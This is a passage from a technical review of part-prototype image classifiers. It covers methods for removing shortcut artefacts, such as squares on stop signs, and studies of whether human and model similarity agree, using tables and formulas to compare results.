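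PRP, which traces a prototype's score back to individual pixels, helps explain these failures. In the run with the square on half the signs, PRP maps of a marked test image showed all ten stop-sign prototypes responding to the square, seven of them strongly. One map highlighted both the square and the letters "ST". Because receptive fields are wide, the latent patch over the letters can also carry information about the square, and ProtoPNet's loss doesn't require the network to keep the two in separate prototypes.

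### Filtering the training images

Gautam and colleagues concluded that it is better to remove the artefact from the data than from the network. Their method computes one PRP map per prototype for every training image of the affected class, which gives ten "views" of each image. A clustering algorithm then uses all ten views to sort the images into two groups, ideally one with the square and one without.

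The table compares the share of images that several algorithms put in the right group with the share for SpRAy, an earlier method that clusters a single heat map per image. It includes results for a run in which a fifth of the stop signs had the square.

| Clustering method | Square on half | Square on a fifth | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoMVC (neural network) | 100% | 97.3% | 78.6% |
| Co-Reg (spectral clustering) | 99.6% | 94.5% | 99.4% |
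| WMSC (weighted spectral clustering) | 99.4% | 97.4% | 99.4% |
| MCGC (shared similarity graph) | 67.5% | 80.0% | 91.6% |
| SpRAy | 64.7% | 72.9% | 97.6% |

The square was on a fifth of the signs, so putting every image in the "clean" group would be 80% accurate. MCGC and SpRAy did no better than that. The multiple views seem to matter. The best result from a single prototype's maps put all 696 marked signs in one group, along with 643 of the 696 clean signs. Joining the ten maps and applying SpRAy didn't work either. Someone auditing real data wouldn't know in advance which algorithm to trust, and would have to look at the groups.

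The intended last step is to discard the marked images and retrain, but Gautam and colleagues report no accuracy for a retrained network. Retraining could fail even with 97.4% clustering accuracy, which would misplace about 36 of the 1,392 stop signs. Any marked images left in the training set would all be stop signs, so the square would still predict the class perfectly, though it would appear in few images. Filtering also can't help when every stop sign has the square, because it would leave no stop signs to train on.

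### Penalising rejected prototypes

Another approach is to retrain the network to avoid whatever a person has rejected. *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2022) presents a version called ProtoPDebug. For each prototype, a person looks at the five or ten training images that match it best and marks matches that show an artefact. The program cuts out the matched region, runs it through the backbone and adds the result to a list of forbidden examples. The person can also mark good matches as worth keeping.

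Let $\mathbf P_y$ be the prototypes of class $y$, $F_y$ its forbidden examples, $V_y$ its valued ones, and $s$ ProtoPNet's similarity score. With $C$ classes, the forgetting and remembering losses are

$$L_{\text{forget}}=\frac1C\sum_y\max_{\mathbf p\in \mathbf P_y,\ \mathbf f\in F_y}s(\mathbf p,\mathbf f),\qquad L_{\text{remember}}=-\frac1C\sum_y\min_{\mathbf p\in \mathbf P_y,\ \mathbf v\in V_y}s(\mathbf p,\mathbf v).$$

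The forgetting loss penalises the closest match between a class's prototypes and its forbidden examples. In these experiments $\varepsilon$ was $10^{-8}$, so the penalty is 18.4 for an exact match and small for a distant one. The remembering loss decreases as the weakest match with a valued example gets stronger. Training adds both to ProtoPNet's usual loss, and the person then inspects the new prototypes. The forgetting loss stays active during retraining, so, unlike deletion, it can stop a prototype from drifting back to the artefact.

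In the first test, the training photographs of three of the five bird species had a coloured square, a different colour for each species, and the test photographs had none. ProtoPDebug received one example of each square. It matched the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of a ProtoPNet trained on photographs without squares. IAIA-BL, an older method that penalises matches on pixels a person has marked as irrelevant, did not improve when given three marked images. Even with every training image marked, it scored lower than the ProtoPNet trained without squares.

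Natural backgrounds were harder to remove. Bontempelli and colleagues chose five species that ProtoPNet tended to recognise by their surroundings. After two rounds of feedback, the average F1 score rose from 0.56 to 0.62, mostly because the score for one hummingbird, the green violetear, rose from 0.67 to 0.83. Corrections sometimes exposed new shortcuts. When the researchers rejected tree branches for one species, the network learned a prototype for a chain instead.

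They also trained a network to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays and tested it on X-rays from other collections. Three rounds of feedback, mainly rejecting regions outside the body and on the arms, raised the F1 score from 0.26 to 0.54. Because the test X-rays came from new sources, this is better evidence than a test on the original collections would be. But the network still makes many errors at a score of 0.54, and the researchers note that a medical expert could give more detailed feedback about the lungs.

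These results depend on two changes to ProtoPNet. The researchers froze the pre-trained backbone, so training couldn't adapt it to the artefact. They also switched off projection because it tended to pull prototypes towards artefacts. The wrong thing could still end up on the forbidden list, because the cut-outs come from enlarged similarity maps, which may misplace the region.

### Learning from ratings

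Li, Netzorg and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Prototypical Visual Explanations with Reward Reweighing, Reselection, and Retraining*, ask people for ratings instead of rejections. Crowd workers rated 700 pairs of a prototype and a bird photograph from 1 to 5, mainly by how well the highlighted region overlapped the bird. The researchers used 500 of these ratings to train a reward model, a network that predicts which of two pairs people would rate higher. It was right in 90.1% of comparisons between the other 200 pairs.

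Their method, R3, first moves poorly rated prototypes towards latent patches in images where the reward is high. If $r_i$ is the predicted reward for prototype $\mathbf p$ on image $i$ of its class and $\mathbf z_i$ is the nearest latent patch in that image, it maximises

$$\sum_i\frac{r_i}{100\,\|\mathbf z_i-\mathbf p\|^2+1}.$$

This step moves prototypes only slightly, so a prototype on the background stays there. R3 therefore replaces the worst prototypes with randomly chosen latent patches whose reward is high enough. Finally, it retrains the whole network with ProtoPNet's ordinary loss.

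For a VGG-19 backbone, accuracy on CUB-200-2011 fell from 77.6% to 50.4% when the prototypes changed and recovered to 79.6% after retraining. Averaged over six networks, the share of the strongest activation that fell on the bird, as measured on the enlarged maps, rose from 73% to 87%. This increase doesn't show that R3 removes artefacts, because the test photographs came from the same dataset as the training photographs.

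The final stage might bring an artefact back, since it uses the original loss and images but not the ratings. The rating scale also works poorly for artefacts on the object itself. If people rated matches by their overlap with a stop sign, a prototype for the yellow square could score well.

Some prototypes mix an artefact with something useful, so neither keeping nor rejecting them is right. In *Personalized Interpretability*, Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues (2025) let a person split such a prototype in PIP-Net. The person sorts some of its patches into two groups, and the program copies the prototype and trains each copy on one group. In principle, an auditor could then delete only the copy that matches the artefact, but the researchers did not test this.

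### Choosing among equally good models

After rejecting a prototype, a person may have to wait hours for the model to retrain. Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, avoid this wait by computing many good models in advance. A Rashomon set is the set of all models whose loss is close to the lowest achievable. Their method, Proto-RSet, keeps the backbone and prototypes fixed and varies only the last layer, in which each prototype can support only its own class.

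Let $\mathbf w^*$ be the best weights, $\ell(\mathbf w^*)$ their loss on the training data, and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the loss rises around $\mathbf w^*$. The acceptable weights are approximately those with

$$\tfrac12(\mathbf w-\mathbf w^*)^\top H(\mathbf w-\mathbf w^*)\le\theta-\ell(\mathbf w^*).$$

The limit $\theta$ was usually 1.1 times the lowest loss. The set of models within this limit is an ellipsoid, so when a user rejects prototype $j$, the program only has to find the part of the ellipsoid where $w_j=0$. If there is none, it reports that removing the prototype would raise the loss above $\theta$. Otherwise the user gets a new model within seconds. The other weights can change considerably. In one example, removing a prototype roughly doubled the weight of another.

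Under this approximation, the smallest increase in loss from removing prototype $j$ is

$$\frac{(w_j^*)^2}{2\,(H^{-1})_{jj}}.$$

The denominator is large when other prototypes can do the same job. If several prototypes detect the same artefact, removing one raises the loss only slightly, because the others can take over. This happened with the stop signs, where the researchers also changed only the last layer after deleting prototypes. Proto-RSet guarantees that a rejected prototype has zero weight, but the artefact may still influence the model's predictions.

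For their user study, Donnelly and colleagues put squares on the training photographs of 100 bird species, using a different colour for each species, and left the photographs of the other 100 species unchanged. The validation photographs had no squares. Thirty-one people removed an average of 81 prototypes each, and the researchers applied the same removals with four methods.

| Method | Change in validation accuracy (percentage points) | Computing time |
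|---|---|---|
| Deletion only | −6.4 ± 2.9 | Almost none |
| Deletion, then refitting the last layer | −0.6 ± 0.6 | 8.4 minutes |
| ProtoPDebug | +0.8 ± 10.4 | 93.7 minutes |
| Proto-RSet | −0.5 ± 0.7 | 2.1 minutes |

Proto-RSet was the fastest method that avoided a large loss of accuracy, and ProtoPDebug's results varied widely. But removing the prototypes with Proto-RSet did not improve the network's validation accuracy. The researchers had deliberately chosen a network with a large gap between training and validation accuracy, a sign that it had overfitted to the squares. If a repair makes the network rely more on the birds, its accuracy on photographs without squares should rise.

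In the models produced from one user's feedback, seven prototypes still focused on squares with Proto-RSet, compared with 21 with ProtoPDebug. The user had overlooked all seven of the Proto-RSet prototypes. These counts are based on the boxes drawn around each match, so they would miss a prototype that responds to a square outside its box.

In a second case, the researchers edited a skin-lesion classifier that had 21 prototypes. They wanted to remove ten that duplicated others or didn't focus on the lesion. Removing nine raised accuracy from 70.4% to 71.0%, but Proto-RSet blocked the removal of the tenth. When they removed it anyway, accuracy fell to 57.9%.

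They then added 25 randomly chosen latent patches as new prototypes and removed nine that showed background. With the additions, they could remove all ten original targets and keep the accuracy at 70.4%. A refusal therefore means that the available prototypes can't replace the rejected one, not that the rejected one shows something medically relevant.

### Changing the data that the network relearns from

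Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, argue that removal alone fails when the remaining prototypes still carry the unwanted signal, and that retraining on the same biased data can bring the signal back. Their method, CBDebug, uses the rejected prototypes to change the training data. It records how strongly each training image matches them, then trains a small classifier to distinguish the real pairs of match scores and labels from pairs with shuffled labels. If $\eta$ is the estimated probability that an image's pair is shuffled, the image gets the weight

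$$u=\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}.$$

Images that follow the unwanted pattern get low weights, and exceptions get high ones. In the invented dataset of cows and sheep, a perfect classifier would give cows with the photographer's logo a weight of 0.5, cows without it 1.09, and sheep 0.93. Reweighting alone can't solve this case, because every photograph with the logo still shows a cow.

CBDebug therefore also pastes patches of the rejected prototypes into training images without changing their labels, most often into images with low weights. Some images of sheep would then contain the logo too. Finally, it retrains the network on the altered data.

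Six people tested the method by rejecting background prototypes in PIP-Nets trained on Waterbirds and MetaShift, both of which have misleading context. The table shows accuracy on the worst-performing combination of class and context, such as waterbirds on land.

| Method | Waterbirds | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|
| Original PIP-Net | 71.9% | 52.4% |
| Removal only | 74.4% | 55.0% |
| Removal and ordinary retraining | 72.5% | 53.3% |
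| ProtoPDebug | 71.6% | 52.4% |
| CBDebug | 79.4% | 57.3% |

As with the stop signs, ordinary retraining undid most of the benefit of removal. CBDebug did better, but its 79.4% is still well below its average of 93.7% on Waterbirds, and the result varied by about 4 points between sessions. ProtoPDebug had worked on coloured squares but didn't help here, possibly because a few cut-outs can represent a square, while water and woodland look different in every photograph.

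Enouen and Galhotra also tried a classifier that uses written concepts instead of patches. After users removed concepts such as "beach" and "lake", ordinary retraining gave weight to "water" and "bamboo". CBDebug replaced the removed concepts mostly with features of the birds.

### When each repair should work

Any repair needs two tests. On images without the artefact, the repaired network should be about as accurate as one trained on clean data. On images where the artefact appears with the wrong class, such as a yellow square on a speed-limit sign, the artefact should not change the prediction. The first test alone can miss a shortcut, as the attack on the stop signs showed.

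| Repair | When it should work | Results on these tests |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting prototypes | Only those prototypes detect the artefact, and the others can identify the class | Failed on stop signs; mostly worked for stickers in PIP-Net |
| Deleting, then changing the last layer | As above, since any remaining trace of the artefact can gain weight | Failed on stop signs; no gain on birds without squares |
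| Retraining with forbidden examples | A few examples capture the artefact | Matched clean training for coloured squares; no gain on Waterbirds |
| Retraining with ratings | The ratings penalise the artefact, and retraining doesn't restore it | Untested |
| Filtering images and retraining | Enough images of the class lack the artefact, and the filter finds nearly all the others | Clustering worked well; retrained network untested |
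| Reweighting and pasting | Patches can reproduce the artefact in images of other classes | Partial improvement on Waterbirds and MetaShift |

Testing has to come after the last training step. If Gautam and colleagues had stopped before refitting the last layer, the stop-sign network would have seemed free of the square.

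## Whether the model's "looks like" matches a person's

A person can misread what a match means even when the crop shows exactly the pixels behind it. A "this looks like that" explanation assumes that the network and the person judge likeness in the same way. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, split this assumption into two claims about ProtoPNet. Patches that are close in the latent space should look alike to a person, and vice versa.

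ProtoPNet's training enforces neither claim, because its loss includes no human judgement of likeness. Hoffmann and colleagues argue that a person can understand the network only if both claims hold. Otherwise the person would have to interpret the latent vectors directly, which the patches were supposed to make unnecessary.

### A head that matches a stomach

To test the first claim, Hoffmann and colleagues trained ProtoPNets on CUB-200-2011 with three backbones. They took a correctly classified photograph and one of its strongest prototypes, for example one that showed a bird's head and matched the head in the photograph. A program then searched for small pixel changes that would move the match to the bird's stomach. If $S$ is the set of grid cells at the head, $T$ the set at the stomach, and $g_c$ the prototype's similarity score at cell $c$, the program looked for noise $\delta$ that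 maximises

$$\frac1{|T|}\sum_{c\in T}g_c(x+\delta)-\frac1{|S|}\sum_{c\in S}g_c(x+\delta),\qquad |\delta_i|\le\frac{8}{255}.$$

The limit keeps every colour value within 8 of its original on the usual 0 to 255 scale, a change too small for a person to see. In the paper's example, the head prototype ended up matching the stomach more strongly than it had matched the head, but the network still predicted the correct species. One likely reason is that ProtoPNet ignores where a match occurs, so the match can move without changing the logits much.

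The researchers also measured how often this works. They tried to move the five strongest matches in each of 200 correctly classified photographs, counting a photograph as a success if at least one match moved. They then repeated the test on networks that had undergone adversarial training, which adds harmful noise to training images so that the network learns to resist it.

| Backbone and training | Accuracy on unaltered photographs | Photographs in which a match moved |
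|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary | 75.8% | 99.5% |
| ResNet-18, adversarial | 56.3% | 34.0% |
| ResNet-34, ordinary | 79.6% | 93.0% |
| ResNet-34, adversarial | 58.8% | 27.0% |

Adversarial training made the matches much harder to move, but it cost about 20 percentage points of accuracy.

The experiment refutes the first claim as a general rule, since a stomach can be very close to a head in the latent space. It doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary photographs, which contain no such noise. Hoffmann and colleagues don't find the result very surprising.

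### Compression that no patch reveals

Hoffmann and colleagues consider their second experiment more relevant in practice. JPEG compression discards some of an image's detail and leaves traces that people barely notice. They chose 100 of the 200 bird species at random, heavily compressed all the photographs of those species, and trained ProtoPNets on the compressed and uncompressed photographs together, so that compression artefacts were associated with half of the classes.

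They then showed the networks test photographs of the compressed species with and without compression. The two versions look nearly the same to a person, so by the second claim they should match the same prototypes about equally well. But in the paper's examples, the strongest prototype's score dropped sharply without compression, and other prototypes became the strongest matches.

The networks had learned to rely on the compression. They were 80% to 82% accurate on test photographs compressed in the same way as the training set, but only 45% to 50% accurate on the original photographs. A network would score 45% if, for example, it recognised 80% of the birds from the species whose training photographs were left uncompressed and 10% of those from the other half. The explanations still looked normal, and a person who saw a bird's head next to a similar head from a training photograph would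 have had no reason to suspect the compression.

Compression could differ between classes by accident, for instance if two hospitals save their scans differently. But the experiment doesn't show that every ProtoPNet is this sensitive to compression. In this dataset, detecting compression halved the number of candidate species, so training rewarded the network for separating images that look alike to a person.

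As a remedy, Hoffmann and colleagues compressed each training image with a probability of 50%, regardless of species. This made the similarity scores much steadier, though not completely steady. They say that both this and adversarial training reduce accuracy, but the reductions differ greatly in size. On the original photographs, the networks trained with random compression were 76% to 78% accurate, at most 2 percentage points below ordinary ProtoPNets. This remedy only works for an artefact that somebody already suspects.

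Simple changes to a photograph can also alter the matches. In *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (2023), Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues cropped a photograph of a western grebe to its head. Two of ProtoPNet's three closest prototypes then came from other species. When they rotated the photograph by 25 degrees, one of the three showed the background of a photograph of another species. This is a single example, and the same changes did not affect ProtoTree's decisions.

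### Bird species and car parts

*Birds look like cars* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) reports that a ProtoViT bird classifier was 85.7% accurate when its prototypes were patches of cars, compared with 87.2% when they were patches of birds.

A network can classify an image correctly using prototypes that look nothing like it to a person, because classification depends only on relative similarity. Suppose a network uses car parts as prototypes for bird species. If a bird's wing has a cosine similarity of 0.3 to the car door that represents its own species and 0.1 to the car parts that represent the others, the network gets the species right.

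Some of the matches seem to make sense. One prototype appears to link black wings with black car doors, and another links a bird's eye with a headlight. Baniecki and Biecek warn that such readings may come from confirmation bias, the tendency to notice what supports one's existing beliefs. The same can happen with ordinary bird prototypes, so if people can find a sensible explanation for matching an eye with a headlight, finding one for matching two beaks is weak evidence that the network uses the beak's shape.

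The result doesn't show how well patches describe an ordinarily trained network. Ordinary training would never give a bird classifier car prototypes, because projection takes the nearest patch from photographs of the right species. That patch may well resemble the patches it matches for reasons a person would recognise, but accuracy can't confirm this, since it hardly changes when the resemblance is absent.

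Ordinary training can also produce prototypes that don't resemble their matches. In *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023) trained TesNet to distinguish seven groups of cats, dogs and related animals with only one prototype per class. The model was about 88% accurate, but its prototypes looked very little like the regions they matched.

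### What people make of the matches

Experiments with people can test whether the matches look right to them. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested ProtoPNet, ProtoTree, BagNet and Grad-CAM heat maps, mostly on bird photographs, in 19 online studies with 50 participants each. Participants saw no species names, so they had to rely on the explanations. The researchers simplified the explanations by showing ProtoPNet's pairs of prototype and matched region without the scores, and by asking participants to make only the last two decisions in a ProtoTree.

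Participants rated how similar each prototype was to its matched region. For ProtoTree, the correlation between their ratings and the network's scores was practically zero (0.06). For ProtoPNet, the rank correlation was −0.25 in one study and −0.52 in another, and neither differed significantly from zero.

These figures are weaker evidence of disagreement than they seem. ProtoPNet's p-values, 0.49 and 0.12, are what you would get from about ten data points, so the test could easily have missed a real relationship. A narrow range of scores can also hide agreement. In a ProtoTree example from the study that Elhadri and colleagues reproduce, all the matches score between 0.960 and 0.993. People might agree with the network that these matches are better than random pairs, even if they rank the matches differently.

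In the "agreement" task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the "distinction" task, they saw explanations for four possible species and chose the one they thought was right, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The distinction results below are for photographs the network classified correctly.

| Method | Correct predictions that people accepted | Wrong predictions that people accepted | Right choice among four |
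|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |

With every explanation method, people accepted more than half of the wrong predictions. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. But no group judged predictions without an explanation, so the study can't separate the effect of the explanations from a general tendency to agree. Such a group would have had no basis for judging them, because the researchers had hidden the species names.

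ProtoPNet had the largest gap between correct and wrong predictions, about 20 percentage points, so its patches carried some information. ProtoTree's gap was only 3 points. Participants answered 86.5% of the questions about a simple practice tree correctly, so ProtoTree's tree structure was probably not the cause.

People still liked having explanations. They would switch to a model without them only if it were more accurate, by 6.2% on average for low-risk uses such as identifying birds and by 10.9% for high-risk uses such as driving. They rated their understanding of a method slightly lower after learning how they had done on the task.

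### Clear patches and unclear matches

Davoodi and colleagues criticise *HIVE* for testing only two part-prototype methods on one dataset, and for asking people to rate similarity on a scale whose steps people may interpret differently. They also object to ProtoPNet's rectangles, which can include parts of a bird when the network responded to the background. In their own experiments, they outlined the region where the similarity map was above 70%, and mostly asked people to choose between two options.

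The paper compares six part-prototype networks and ACE on birds, cars and the seven groups of animals. Two of the networks are variants of ProtoPNet. SPARROW adds loss terms meant to make prototypes distinct and narrow in scope, and Deformable ProtoPNet lets the pieces of a prototype shift position. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, judged the items after passing a qualification test. The paper reports how many items they judged but not how many workers took part.

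In the first test, workers looked at pairs of prototypical patches and chose those that showed a relevant, identifying part of the subject and nothing else. In the second, they looked at prototypes next to the regions they matched and chose the matches in which the two were similar. In either test, they could also answer "both" or "none". In the third, they guessed the network's predicted class from its ten strongest prototypes. The tests covered 1,304 pairs of patches, 1,984 pairs of matches and 607 explanations.

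| Method | Patches people found clear | Matches people found similar | Predictions people guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | not tested |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% | 89.9% |
| ACE | 53.3% | 30.6% | not tested |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% | 85.4% |

A patch can be clear without looking like the part of the image the model matches it to. Nearly nine in ten of ProtoTree's patches made sense on their own, but people saw a resemblance in only about a third of its matches. Even for TesNet, they found fewer than half of the matches similar.

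How often people agree with the network's matches depends on how they are asked, so the 43% shouldn't be read as the share of matches on which they agree. ACE doesn't make matches of this kind, so the second test used pairs of patches from the same ACE cluster, and people found them similar only 31% of the time. In ACE's own study, people correctly picked the odd segment out of six 99% of the time. That task is easier than deciding whether two patches are alike, and the two studies used different images. The ranking of the methods is probably more reliable than the percentages.

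The high scores in the third test are weak evidence about the patches, because workers could find the answer without looking at any birds. Each prototype came with a class number and a confidence value, so workers only had to see which class number appeared most often with high confidence. The scores show that the scoring rule is easy to follow, except in ProtoPool, which shares its prototypes between classes. Davoodi and colleagues also used only photographs for which the ten strongest prototypes alone led to the same prediction as the whole network. On the bird dataset, this was true of only 12% of ProtoPool's predictions.

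Sinhamahapatra and colleagues avoided the need for bird expertise by testing 15 people on ten everyday classes, such as toasters and airliners. People shown the prototypes of one class named it correctly 98% of the time for ProtoPNet and 55% for ProtoTree. But only 27% of ProtoPNet's prototypes and 20% of ProtoTree's were unanimously rated useful for identifying the class. A few good patches can be enough for people to identify a class, even if the rest mean little to them.

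### Studies from 2025 and 2026

More recent studies mostly test networks built on foundation models, and report better results. *Tell me why* (2025), a paper on such networks, took 50 random images for each prototype from those in which the prototype had influenced the prediction. It reports that, on average, 86% of a prototype's images fitted a single category, such as "breast" or "human". For seventeen prototypes, all the images fitted one category. Another prototype showed text such as photographers' signatures, which may be an artefact.

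In *DisParQ*, Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues (2026) gave 120 people a task closer to what the network does. Participants saw a prototype and four regions of a new image, and chose the region that the prototype corresponded to. The study covered birds, cars and PartImageNet, a dataset with labelled object parts. It compared the researchers' own method, DisParQ, with PIP-Net, whose alignment loss was meant to make prototypes agree with human perception, and with CFM, which finds concepts using a model trained on images and text.

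| Method | Right region among four | Share known, if people otherwise guessed |
|---|---|---|
| DisParQ | 69% | 59% |
| PIP-Net | 60% | 47% |
| CFM | 53% | 37% |
| Guessing | 25% | 0% |

The last column assumes that people either knew the answer or picked at random. Participants did far better than chance with all three methods, so human and model similarity clearly overlap. They also rated DisParQ's prototypes as significantly more consistent than those of the other two methods. But the test only measures whether people can locate the match, and someone can pick out the right wheel of a car without knowing what about it caused the match.

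Ratings on a five-point scale, which Davoodi and colleagues consider unreliable, are still common. Pardyl and colleagues used one to measure consistency, and *ProDG* (2026) used one to measure how similar artificially generated prototypes look to an input image.

In medicine, the relevant judgement is an expert's. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Prototype Networks for Medical Image Analysis* (2025) compared prototypes learned from mammograms and images of bowel polyps with boxes that physicians had drawn. The overlap, as a share of the total area the two regions cover, averaged 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.29. For two boxes of equal size, 0.25 means each shares 40% of its area with the other. The large spread means some prototypes fitted the physicians' boxes much better than others. Part of the mismatch could come from badly placed crops, so the figure reflects both what the network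 responds to and how the method draws that region.

### Saying in what respect two patches match

Some researchers have tried to make the patches less ambiguous by stating why they match. Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, alter an image and measure how much a prototype's similarity score falls. They change five properties separately:

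- hue, by shifting all the colours
- saturation, by blending the image with a grey version of itself
- contrast, by blending it with a uniform grey
- shape, by warping it along a wave
- texture, by smoothing away fine detail

They set the strength of each change so that all five move the latent patches by the same average distance. Otherwise a property might seem important only because its change was more drastic.

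If $g_k$ is a prototype's score for image $k$ and $\hat g_k$ the score at the same place after the change, the property's importance for that image is $g_k-\hat g_k$. Its overall importance for the prototype is a weighted average over the training images:

$$\phi=\frac{\sum_k (g_k-\hat g_k)\,g_k}{\sum_k g_k}.$$

The weights keep images that lack the feature from diluting the result. For example, if changing the hue lowers the score from 4 to 2.5 in an image that shows a prototype's red feet, and from 0.3 to 0.2 in one that doesn't, the plain average drop is 0.8, while the weighted average is 1.4.

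In a ProtoPNet trained on birds, the visual features that mattered most for a prototype sometimes differed from those a person would expect. One prototype showed red webbed feet, but hue mattered much more than shape, and its closest matches among other species had red feet without webbing. Another showed a red eye, but hue mattered little, and it matched birds with black eyes surrounded by light and dark stripes. Several prototypes of the white pelican looked much the same, although one depended mainly on shape and contrast and another on texture.

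The evidence for these scores is mostly such examples. Nauta and colleagues also compared scores from training and test photographs and report no significant difference, but their p-values are extremely small, which would normally indicate a significant one. The image changes also overlap, since smoothing an image slightly alters its shapes. And the method can only identify properties on its list. Smoothing would also remove some traces of JPEG compression, so for the networks trained on compressed bird photographs, the method might give "texture" a high score, and a person would then look for the explanation in the feathers.

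In *LucidPPN*, Pach, Lewandowska and colleagues (2024) object that a statement such as "colour is important" doesn't specify which colour. Their network, LucidPPN, separates colour from everything else before making any comparison. One branch receives a greyscale version of the photograph, and the other receives a version shrunk to the size of the latent grid. The second branch processes each pixel separately, so it can respond to a colour but not to a pattern.

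Both branches give each grid cell a score between 0 and 1 for every object part of every class, such as "head of a cardinal". LucidPPN multiplies the two scores at each cell, keeps the highest product for each part, and averages over the $K$ parts of a class:

$$\hat y_m=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ \max_{h,w}\ z^{\text{grey}}_{km}(h,w)\;z^{\text{colour}}_{km}(h,w).$$

If a head scores 0.9 for shape and texture but 0.2 for colour, the product is 0.18, and the explanation can show that the head has the right form but the wrong colour. People see grey patches, a bar with the matching colours, and colour patches. During training, a separate model that divides birds into parts supplies masks, so that each numbered prototype shows the same part in every species.

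Pach and colleagues report that people who saw LucidPPN's explanations identified the correct class more often than people who saw PIP-Net's. Colour was unimportant when LucidPPN classified photographs of cars, which makes sense because most car models come in many colours.

LucidPPN doesn't completely separate colour from shape and texture. A greyscale image still shows brightness, so the difference between a black wing and a white one reaches both branches. Elhadri and colleagues point out that LucidPPN doesn't explain the roles of shape and texture, and still consider the gap between human and model similarity unresolved. The greyscale branch could also pick up compression traces that the explanation wouldn't show.

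DisParQ separates what a part is from how it looks. For each image, it picks at most 16 prototypes from a shared set of 1,024 and assigns every position in the image to one of them. For each prototype, it then computes the difference between the average latent patch in the matched region and the prototype, and replaces this difference with the closest entries from a learned list. Pardyl and colleagues call the result an attribute. For example, a prototype might record only that a car has a wheel, while the attribute records what kind of wheel it is. Removing the attributes lowered the accuracy of a linear classifier by 12.2 percentage points, so much of what distinguishes the classes is in how the parts look. But the attributes have no names, so a person has to compare patches to work out what each one means.

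## Whether the patches shown account for the decision

The three prototypes displayed for the red-bellied woodpecker supplied only about half of that species' score, so someone who sees three matching patches may mistake them for the whole reason behind the prediction. The displayed patches account for the decision only if they would determine the class regardless of the scores of the prototypes not shown.

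*Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) turns this requirement into a definition. An abductive latent explanation is a set of statements about an image's latent patches, such as "the bottom-right patch scores 8 against this prototype". The set is sufficient if the model assigns the same class to every latent representation that fits the statements.

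### One beak is not enough

The paper's example network uses five prototypes to distinguish emperor penguins from royal penguins. The table gives its weights and its scores for one photograph. The last three columns show other scores the network could have produced.

| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Score in the photograph | Counter-example | Worst case if only the royal beak is shown | Worst case if the neck patch is shown too |
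|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor's beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 8 | 3 |
| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 | 8 | 3 |
| Black back and white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 3 |
| Royal's beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal's yellow crests | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total for emperor** | | | 47 | 137 | 216 | 81 |
| **Total for royal** | | | 115 | 115 | 120 | 95 |

The network labels the photograph "royal", by 115 to 47. If it displays only its strongest match, the explanation is that the bird has a royal penguin's beak. This also implies that no other prototype scored above 8, but the other scores could vary widely below that limit. In the paper's counter-example, the royal beak is still the strongest match, with a score of 8, but "emperor" wins by 137 to 115.

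To check whether an explanation is sufficient, one gives each hidden score the value that would hurt the predicted class most, which is its upper limit if the prototype favours the rival and 0 if it favours the predicted class. If only the royal beak is shown, the emperor penguin could beat the predicted royal penguin by 216 to 120. If the neck patch is shown as well, the royal penguin wins even in the worst case, by 95 to 81.

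The neck patch is evidence for the emperor, but including it makes the explanation sufficient. It is the second-strongest match, with a score of 3, so each of the three prototypes that remain hidden can score at most 3.

For a predicted class $c$ and a rival $k$, the test is

$$\sum_j (w_{jc}-w_{jk})\,a_j^*\ \ge\ 0,$$

where $w_{jc}$ is the weight of prototype $j$ for class $c$, and $a_j^*$ is its actual score if the explanation shows it and its worst possible score otherwise. The explanation must pass the test for every rival.

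### Finding a sufficient set

Top-k, the simpler of the paper's two algorithms, adds prototypes in order of score and repeats the test after each one until no rival class can win. Because the order is fixed, this gives the shortest sufficient list that takes prototypes in that order.

The algorithm treats the hidden scores as independent of each other, although some combinations may be impossible. Two prototypes can be so far apart in the latent space that no latent patch is close to both. The other algorithm uses this geometry. Its explanations consist of pairs, each giving the distance $d$ between one latent patch $\mathbf z$ and one prototype. By the triangle inequality, a known distance to prototype $\mathbf p_j$ limits the distance to any other prototype $\mathbf p_i$:

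$$|d(\mathbf z,\mathbf p_j)-d(\mathbf p_j,\mathbf p_i)|\ \le\ d(\mathbf z,\mathbf p_i)\ \le\ d(\mathbf z,\mathbf p_j)+d(\mathbf p_j,\mathbf p_i).$$

Suppose a latent patch is at distance 0.2 from one prototype, and that prototype is at distance 3 from a second. The patch must then be between 2.8 and 3.2 from the second prototype, which puts its ProtoPNet score for that prototype between 0.09 and 0.12. One close match can therefore nearly determine the patch's scores for all distant prototypes.

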